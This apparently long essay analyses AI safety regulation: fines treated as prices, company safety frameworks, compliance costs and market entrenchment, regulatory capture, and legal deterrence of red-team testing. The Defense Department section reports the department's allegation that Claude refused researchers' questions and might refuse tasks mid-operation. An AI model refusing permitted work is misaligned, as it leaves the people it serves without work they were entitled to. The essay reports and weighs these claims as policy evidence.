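Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't exploit, until the fine made it a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small. Either could explain why abolishing the fine did not restore the old behaviour.

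The explanation that a fine displaces guilt applies only partly to companies. Their finance departments already compare costs and benefits, so there is often no guilt to displace. But some of the best private safeguards seem to depend partly on the convictions of founders and staff, and a fine could change how they argue about a precaution. The explanation based on uncertainty applies more readily. A developer that fears an unpredictable government response might become less careful if a statute capped the consequences, although a cap on fines offers little reassurance while victims can still sue.

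The size of the fine also matters. The day-care fine was small, and the experiment gives no reason to think a large one would have failed. SB 53's $1 million cap is small compared with the penalties in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a model had cost $500 million in computing, the first penalty could have reached $50 million.

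If a required test would delay a model's release by five days and each day were worth $10 million in sales, paying a $1 million fine would be $49 million cheaper than obeying. The company might well run the test anyway to avoid repeated fines and damage to its reputation, but the fine alone would not be reason enough. Legislators can avoid this by linking penalties to the harm or to the profit from breaking the rule, or by giving officials the power to stop a release. If a fine equalled the full expected harm, it would do no damage for companies to treat it as a price, because they would pay it only when the release was worth more than the harm. But a company cannot pay a fine larger than its own value, so this does not work for catastrophes whose harm would exceed that value.

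### What happened to company frameworks

Companies' published safety frameworks are the best place to look for displacement in AI, because they existed before the laws. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the EU duties that began in August 2025.

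Legislators largely copied what the industry was doing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, found that the more demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. These laws therefore require little more than companies would do without regulation. The Laufer model predicts that rules this weak can backfire when they apply to deployers. SB 53 applies to developers, so it is more likely to do harm by making the legal minimum the norm.

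The most visible weakening came on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the company's commitment to slow down or stop. The same revision set out a safety roadmap, risk reports and procedures for outside review of those reports. These measures made the framework stronger on disclosure, which SB 53 also emphasises.

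That pattern fits displacement, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. If this is true, the cause was too little regulation, and Anthropic might have kept its promise if a rule had made rivals pause too. But a company that wanted to drop a burdensome commitment would also have reason to give this explanation.

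Other companies' changes suggest more safety work, or at least more documentation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. In 2026, OpenAI published a framework that maps its practices to SB 53 and the EU code. Nolan, in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, treats this as the moment when voluntary practices became mandatory. A legal duty makes a practice harder to abandon, but mapping existing practices to the law doesn't show whether OpenAI tests its models any better.

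On this evidence, the laws have probably made disclosure more dependable, and nobody has shown that they reduced safety overall. A better test would track precautions that no law requires, such as delaying a release or limiting access, and compare companies covered by the laws with similar companies that aren't. If displacement is happening, those precautions should shrink first.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

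Governments can also directly target a company's own safeguards. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks, but Anthropic prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic set these limits in its contracts and through safeguards built into the models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

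On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. As far as Anthropic knew, he said, the two limits had not held back military use of Claude. He also reported threats to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He noted that the label would treat Claude as a danger, while invoking the Act would treat it as essential.

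The department argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should make military decisions. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department also feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department supported this fear with two examples: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had raised objections to a possible operation. The two sides even disagree about how broad Anthropic's limits are. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, says that they also rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

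Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He issued designations under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation for violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

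The appeals court decided only that the department's fear was reasonable, not whether removing Claude made anyone safer. Depending on a supplier that can change what its product will do is a real risk, but the department could have dealt with it by buying from someone else, as Amodei conceded it was entitled to do. The designation goes further by stopping contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

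So far Anthropic has kept its safeguards despite the pressure. But the department says it will contract only with companies that accept any lawful use, so any replacement supplier must do without such limits. If the department doesn't want the two prohibited uses, losing the limits changes little in the short run, though keeping them would also barely restrict the department. The limits would matter most if later leaders wanted those uses.

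The larger danger may be the effect on other developers. The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and many safeguards against misuse are built into models in the same way. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The dispute did not prevent it from raising $81.3 billion on the stock market in November. But a smaller developer might decide that it could not afford the fight and leave out a safeguard before any official objected, and outsiders would rarely learn of that decision.

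On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He said the department was not using Claude for war activities or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support.

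## How compliance costs can protect the largest developers

Large companies can usually absorb the cost of a new rule more easily than small ones. Even a rule that legislators wrote to restrain established companies can therefore protect them from competitors, an effect called entrenchment. The effect is strongest when the cost is fixed, so that every company pays about the same amount whatever its size.

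### How a fixed cost favours size

Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to employ a compliance team, keep records and pay for an outside review, at a cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for a company with $50 million. If both earned a profit of 12% of revenue before the rule, the cost reduces the large company's profit from $1.2 billion to $1.195 billion and the small company's from $6 million to $1 million.

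The rule discourages new companies most. Investors who would have put $50 million into a start-up to earn $6 million a year expected a 12% return. The rule cuts that to 2%, and they can probably earn more elsewhere. A company that never finds investors does not appear in any count of business failures, so this loss is easy to miss.

Prices respond more slowly, because a fixed cost does not change what a company spends to serve one more customer. Established companies therefore have no immediate reason to charge more, but they can raise prices later if rivals leave or never arrive. Investment could rise or fall, because a company with fewer challengers has less need to improve its product but may have more money for research.

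A large company can gain from a rule even if it pays far more than anyone else to comply. Suppose a rule costs a large company $50 million a year and a small one $5 million, but also keeps out a competitor that would have taken $100 million of the large company's annual sales. If the large company makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales, keeping them is worth $60 million, so the rule leaves it $10 million a year better off. Knowing which company would bear the largest cost is therefore not enough to tell which would benefit.

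### Concentration and safety

Entrenchment leaves fewer companies in the market, which could help or harm safety. With three serious developers instead of ten, officials have fewer companies to watch, and each company may feel less pressure to cut testing to keep up.

But with fewer developers, customers also depend more heavily on each model, so a single flaw or shutdown affects more of them. The June order that took Fable 5 offline helped prompt the UK government to study how much losing access to American frontier models would harm the country, according to a newspaper report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). There are also fewer independent teams looking for safer methods, and each remaining company has more political influence. There is little direct evidence on which of these effects is larger in AI, so an analyst should not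 automatically count entrenchment as an increase in risk, and should count its cost to customers separately.

### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on entrenchment comes from other industries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

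In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors, and they were more likely to have dropped small vendors than large ones.

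The researchers measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 companies scores 100. The index rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors and from 348 to 436 for advertising vendors. Google and Facebook account for all of the overall rise, since the index fell slightly when the researchers left them out. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival platform, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

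Most of the change was temporary. After 27 weeks the overall index was back at 146, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Johnson and colleagues place less weight on these later figures because the industry was already changing fast and they had no good control group. Weak enforcement could also explain the rebound, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

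Fixed costs may not have caused the shift towards Google. The law made websites nervous about sharing data, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors because those vendors had better products or seemed legally safer. The same could happen in AI. A hospital worried about its own liability might choose a famous developer over a small one. Exempting the small developer from the rule would not help it and might even hurt it, because it would have no official proof of compliance to show the hospital.

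*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR, and 600,000 did in the quarter when it took effect. In all, the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47%.

The missing apps included some that consumers would have valued, because developers often cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it cannot show whether the law was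 worth having.

This study also lacks a true control group. Among apps from EU developers, 42% disappeared in the year after the law took effect, but so did a similar share from developers in India, Japan and four other countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere, or something else was removing apps at the same time. Janßen and colleagues give good reasons to think the law was responsible. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to vanish within a quarter as apps that did not. The number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which a policy change at Google would not explain. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The evidence that the law reduced the number of apps is convincing, but the size of the reduction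 is less certain.

### What happens just below a size limit

Exempting small companies is the obvious remedy, but it can discourage them from growing. In France, many labour rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, *American Economic Review*, 2023) found that the share of firms producing patents drops sharply just below 50 employees.

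A second test makes it more likely that the limit was the cause. Firms normally file more patents when demand grows in their export markets, because they have more reason to innovate. Firms just below the limit responded much less than others. They were not yet paying the extra costs, but a successful invention might have forced them to hire a fiftieth employee. The economists estimate that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%.

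The loss was mostly in small improvements. Firms close to the limit still pursued major inventions, presumably because a big success was worth the cost of crossing it. Frontier developers aim for very large successes, so a modest size limit may discourage them less than the French limit discouraged manufacturers.

### Why frontier AI is different

A small team can write a phone app cheaply, so a few weeks of legal work can make the app unprofitable. Frontier models cost far more to develop. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 calculations costs about $140 million. The leading developers already spend billions on computing.

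An extra $5 million a year in compliance costs will rarely deter a company that can raise $1 billion for computing. At this level, the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance does. Amodei said in a post on X on August 15, 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the greater risks to competition lay in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

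Ferguson also said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If it fell from $1 billion to $50 million, the same $5 million compliance bill would go from 0.5% of that cost to 10%. A rule that hardly affects entry today could then become a serious barrier.

Waiting for approval can cost a developer much more than the paperwork does. Suppose a start-up borrows $1 billion at 10% interest a year to build its only model, and then waits three months for official approval. The interest alone for those months comes to $25 million, and the start-up has nothing else to sell. An established developer can use sales of its older models to cover its costs while it waits.

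Rules for deployers look more like the rules in the app study, because deployers may have little revenue and do not pay for frontier training. When Colorado passed a broad AI law, dozens of small businesses and start-ups there told the governor they feared it would deter innovation, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### What the cost estimates count

Published estimates of what AI rules cost differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. The European Commission issued an official impact assessment for the EU's AI Act in 2021, drawing on a study led by the think tank CEPS. In the same year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher figure in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*

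California had outside economists assess its draft privacy rules, which covered software that makes important decisions about people, for example on jobs or loans. Rinehart (2025) reworked the state's figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the think tank AEI. He also examined a Biden-era proposal that developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

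| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Compliance and verification for one high-risk AI system worth €170,000 | €9,000 to €14,500 |
| CEPS | A quality management system at a company that has none | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| Mueller | An overhead of 17% on AI investment across the economy | €31 billion over five years |
| California | Programmers' time for the automated-decision rules | About $22,000 to $33,000 per business, or $835 million in the first year |
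| Rinehart | California's hours and wages, projected over ten years | $18 billion to $28 billion |
| Commerce Department | Staff time for quarterly reports, if 15 companies were covered | 333 hours a year per company |

The CEPS figure matters most for entrenchment because it is largely a fixed cost. Maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year, which is 7% of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million and less than 0.01% for one with sales of €1 billion. The Commission's figure per system doesn't show this difference. The CEPS researchers objected to Mueller's total because the 17% overhead was meant for companies starting with no such procedures, and because only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. All three European estimates were made before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence about costs for frontier developers.

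Rinehart's ten-year totals appear to be about nine times too high. For automated decisions, he quotes official figures of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. These add up to about $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years, even before discounting future costs. His totals for a related rule on risk assessments are too high by about the same factor. California also narrowed the rules before adopting them.

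His criticism of the official method is stronger. California assumed that businesses would use their own staff, at $56.40 an hour for a risk assessment. A small business without a compliance department may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise its first-year bill from $6,768 to $17,760. This is another way small companies can pay more than large ones for the same duty.

Rinehart also asked three AI models to estimate the hours required. Two of them gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessments, compared with the official 120, while the third gave 90 to 250. These answers are weak evidence that governments underestimate costs, though Rinehart takes them as a sign of it, because the models had no records of what companies spent. He also cites a federal review that found errors in both directions, with one official estimate up to $270 million too low and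 another more than 12 million hours too high.

The Commerce Department's proposal is the closest of these to a rule for frontier developers. Industry groups said the estimate of 333 hours was far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. Even that would be 0.16% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. At that cost, reporting duties are unlikely to keep a serious frontier developer out of the market.

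None of the estimates includes products that companies never launch, which the Cato Institute argues are the main long-run cost of AI regulation. That may be right for small deployers, but compliance budgets don't include this cost, and the app study had to model the whole market to estimate it.

### Stigler's argument

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. A few companies each stand to gain a great deal from these favours, so they lobby hard for them. The cost to each customer is small, so customers rarely organise against them. Stigler pointed out that the US airline regulator, created in 1938, had never approved a new major airline.

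His theory does not fit every case. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most of the large ones objected. But the theory still influences officials who oversee AI companies. Ferguson cited it in a September 2025 speech in Seoul (FTC, 2025).

A company's support for a rule is poor evidence of capture. A developer that sincerely fears its technology would support safety rules, and so would one that wanted to shut out competitors. Other evidence can help to tell these motives apart:

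- The details of the rule may favour established companies in ways that do nothing for safety, for example by exempting models already on the market.
- The company may have opposed an alternative that was equally safe but easier on its rivals.
- Entry may fall after the rule takes effect, compared with a similar market that has no such rule.
- Investors may bid up the shares of established developers when the rule becomes more likely to pass. Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026, so researchers can now try this test on AI rules, although other news also moves share prices.

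### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's critics repeatedly made Stigler's argument in 2026. In August, the investor David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He said an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the US offices that license drivers, would hold up models in long queues and handicap the United States against China.

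In his August 15 post, Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what it requires. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples were the size exemption in SB 53 and tests that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. Kahn, an editor at *Fortune*, largely sided with him. He accepted that large restaurant chains comply with food rules more easily than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

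The dispute grew sharper in September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. He described it as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Ferguson responded that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

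Combining limits on entry with agreement among competitors deserves suspicion because both are on Stigler's list of what industries want. Several antitrust experts said that existing law already allows companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so. But Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together, which is legally riskier than sharing information about security flaws. A waiver could address much of Ferguson's objection if it covered only named safety subjects, excluded discussion of prices and customers, and required an official to attend the talks.

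Opposition also came from people who do not object to regulation itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies with the same commercial interests, though he has his own interest because Cohere competes with them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic when he renewed his appeal to Congress.

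### How well SB 53 protects smaller developers

Under the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must report on new models and safety incidents, even if its revenue is below $500 million. It must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Amodei's post therefore overstates the exemption when it says that the law "completely" exempts any company below a certain level of revenue or training cost.

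These duties are light. The report on a new model has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most developers would publish nearly all of this anyway to attract customers. The expensive work, such as the safety framework and the risk assessments, falls on companies above the revenue limit. A start-up that builds on someone else's model normally has no duties, because it has not trained a frontier model. Amodei is therefore mostly right about who bears the cost, although he is wrong about what the law literally says.

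The bill's history also supports him. Legislators first added a revenue limit of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They later raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. Amodei has said that Anthropic supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it, whereas a company trying to shut out small rivals would have wanted a lower limit.

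The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Several business groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both represent large technology companies. This suggests that most established companies did not see the bill as benefiting them.

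The late amendments point to a different kind of industry influence. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which directly helped the largest developers. Lobbying can make a safety rule too weak as well as too hard on newcomers, and in this case there is better evidence that it weakened the rule.

The exemption could still discourage companies from growing past the limit. Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. When its revenue passes $500 million, it needs another $25 million in sales to recover the cost, so it might prefer to stay just below the limit, as some French firms seem to have done. However, frontier companies can grow very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, to $65 billion,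 according to a report cited by Kahn. At that pace, a company would go from $500 million to $525 million in about a week, so the limit could matter more to a slower-growing developer.

Compliance also weighs more heavily on smaller companies among those above the limit. A company with revenue of $600 million owes the same duties as Anthropic, which is more than 100 times larger. If compliance costs $5 million a year, the smaller company pays 0.8% of its revenue and Anthropic less than 0.01%. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a start-up can become subject to the full duties as soon as a large company takes control of it. This closes a loophole, but it makes start-ups slightly less attractive to buyers.

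Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that start-ups dispute Amodei's argument about exemptions. The cost estimates for SB 53 mostly support his argument. But size exemptions can weaken a safety law. The legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it may then need to pass more legislation.

### Heavier rules

SB 53 is a weak test of Amodei's reply because his newer proposals go much further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". By September he wanted evaluators stationed permanently inside frontier companies and rules to stop model capabilities from outpacing safety work.

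Outside evaluation could cost far more than publishing reports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year. A smaller developer would presumably need less evaluation, but the cost would not shrink in proportion to its revenue, because a dangerous model needs careful testing however little its developer earns.

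Amodei replies that these heavier rules would apply to the most capable models and leave companies that are catching up alone. This would help challengers close the gap but stop them from passing the leaders, because a challenger that reached the frontier would come under the same speed limit. Established companies might accept a smaller lead in return for protection from being overtaken. But several companies with equally good models would probably compete harder on price, which would hurt the leaders. Which effect is larger depends on how long the limit lasts and whether customers can easily switch.

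Legislators can reduce entrenchment without giving up the safety duty. They can phase in duties as a company's revenue rises, instead of imposing them all at one threshold, and give newly covered companies time to prepare. Where a rule requires testing, a public body could run the tests and charge each company the same share of its revenue. At 0.1%, a company with sales of $500 million would pay $500,000 and one with sales of $65 billion would pay $65 million, so neither would gain an advantage from its size. Governments can also reduce the larger barrier, the cost of computing power. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but the plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it.

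## How legal risk can deter safety research and disclosure

A safety law can discourage the work that reveals danger, because testing a dangerous model often looks much like misusing it, and a company's notes on its own faults can become evidence against it in court. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal consequences. Such effects are hard to measure because there is no record of the tests people were deterred from running.

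### A researcher's decision

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop it from helping a criminal hack into a power company. She has to send it hundreds of requests that a criminal might send. The developer's terms of use forbid such requests, so she could lose her account. If the model contacts a real computer during the test, she may break the law on computer misuse. If she sends her results to a colleague abroad, she may need an export licence. The university's lawyers think she is probably safe but won't guarantee it.

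A researcher is deciding whether to test an AI system for safety flaws. The test is worth $1 million to the public, because the developer would fix what she found, but only $20,000 to her in pay and reputation. If she sees a 2% chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $500,000, her expected legal cost is $10,000 and she runs the test. At 5%, the expected cost is $25,000, which would leave her $5,000 worse off, so she drops the test. The public then loses the $1 million benefit, even if no prosecutor ever charges anyone.

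Some deterrence is useful, because an amateur who breaks into a hospital's computers and calls it research can do as much damage as a criminal. But a vague rule may deter a university researcher without deterring the amateur, because only the researcher consults a lawyer.

### A company's decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to search its new AI agent for a serious fault, which it thinks has a 20% chance of existing. The search would cost $1 million and would certainly find the fault if there is one, and the repair would cost another $2 million. If the company doesn't search, an existing fault has a 30% chance of causing a public accident that costs the company $50 million. The law requires the company to report any fault it finds, and the company obeys.

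Not searching costs $3 million on average (0.2 × 0.3 × $50 million). Searching costs $1 million, plus a 20% chance of having to pay for the repair and any penalty that follows the report.

| Penalty for a reported fault | Company's cost of an accident | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $1.4m | $3.0m |
| $1m | $50m | $1.6m | $3.0m |
| $10m | $50m | $3.4m | $3.0m |
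| $10m | $80m | $3.4m | $4.8m |

Once the penalty passes $8 million, the company saves money by not looking. If an accident would also cost outsiders $200 million, not looking exposes them to $12 million of expected harm that a search would have prevented. Cutting the penalty to $1 million makes the search worthwhile again, as does raising the company's cost of an accident to $80 million, for example through heavier fines on companies that failed to look. The incentive to search depends on how much milder the legal consequences are for a fault the company reports than for one revealed by an accident.

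A less scrupulous company would search for faults, fix any it found and say nothing. Its product would be safer, but other developers with the same faults would not learn about them. If reporting a fault brings a $1 million penalty and concealing it has a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty for concealment must exceed $10 million for reporting to have the lower expected penalty. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of exposure to 50%, that threshold would fall to $2 million.

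If companies could escape every consequence of a fault by reporting it, they would have less reason to avoid creating faults. A regulator can limit this problem by reducing only its own penalties, leaving victims free to sue, and refusing leniency for deliberate wrongdoing.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States passed laws that restricted who could work with microbes that could be used as weapons and added many procedural steps to the research. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for harm to this research by comparing papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after the laws. They counted the papers, their authors, the newcomers to each field and the organisations that published together.

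Research grew after 2002 by most of these measures, with more organisations taking part and collaborating more. But the research became two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of funding, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the average for anthrax fell from 17 papers per million dollars to 3.

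The laws may not have caused all of that fall. Graber points out in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the government was also spending much more on this research. If a budget grows tenfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80% even if the law deters nobody. New laboratories also take years to produce results. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the controls made research more expensive, but weak evidence that scientists abandoned it.

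*Pathogen Security* recounts a more serious prediction by two scientists, Casadevall and Relman, that the controls might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological attack. Counting papers cannot test that prediction or show how many thefts or accidents the controls prevented.

### Export rules for hacking tools

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict exports of "intrusion software" to keep surveillance tools away from repressive governments. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, security researchers objected that the wording was too broad. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to tell that company how an attacker could exploit it.

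In 2015 the computer maker HP stopped sponsoring a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to demonstrate unknown flaws in phones so that manufacturers could fix them. The contest's organiser blamed the difficulty of complying with the new controls, which Japan had already adopted. Most of the other harms that critics described were predictions, and many of the critics sold security products. The United States withdrew its draft and renegotiated the agreement, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyberattacks. The effects of the 2015 draft are unknown because it was never adopted, but the episode shows that legislators can exempt defensive work from controls on dangerous tools.

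### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner struck a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, fills this gap. Pilots and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how many people would have kept quiet without the protection.

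Denmark provides a better test. A 2001 law there let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. They filed about 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Danish airspace had almost certainly not become three times as dangerous, so controllers had probably left most of these events unreported before the law. However, the law also made reporting compulsory and punished failure to report, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the duty to report.

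Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides one person among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and anyone in the industry could guess which one a detailed report described. A reporting scheme for AI would therefore have to rely more on lighter penalties and less on anonymity.

### Safe harbours for testing AI

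A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments to independent researchers who test their models in good faith, in the public interest and by the established rules for disclosing security flaws. The legal commitment is not to take legal action against these researchers for their testing, and the technical commitment is not to close their accounts for it.

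In the earlier example, a commitment that cut the researcher's risk of a dispute from 5% to 1% would reduce her expected legal cost to $5,000, and she would run the test. Her protection would depend largely on who decides whether she acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that companies should not have sole discretion, because a company embarrassed by a finding would be judging the researcher who reported it.

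Legal protections for people who test AI systems have been adopted piecemeal. In October 2024, US copyright officials refused to exempt AI testers from a ban on bypassing digital locks. They reasoned that the testers' main obstacle was the companies' own account rules, which a copyright exemption would not change. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard promise to protect AI researchers, but it protects them only from companies that choose to adopt it.

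A company's promise not to sue also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, which matters most where the test itself is a crime. The UK's ban on AI-made child abuse images prevented developers from testing whether their own models could produce them. An amendment the government announced in November 2025 allows ministers to authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests, under conditions meant to keep the images from leaking and to look after the testers.

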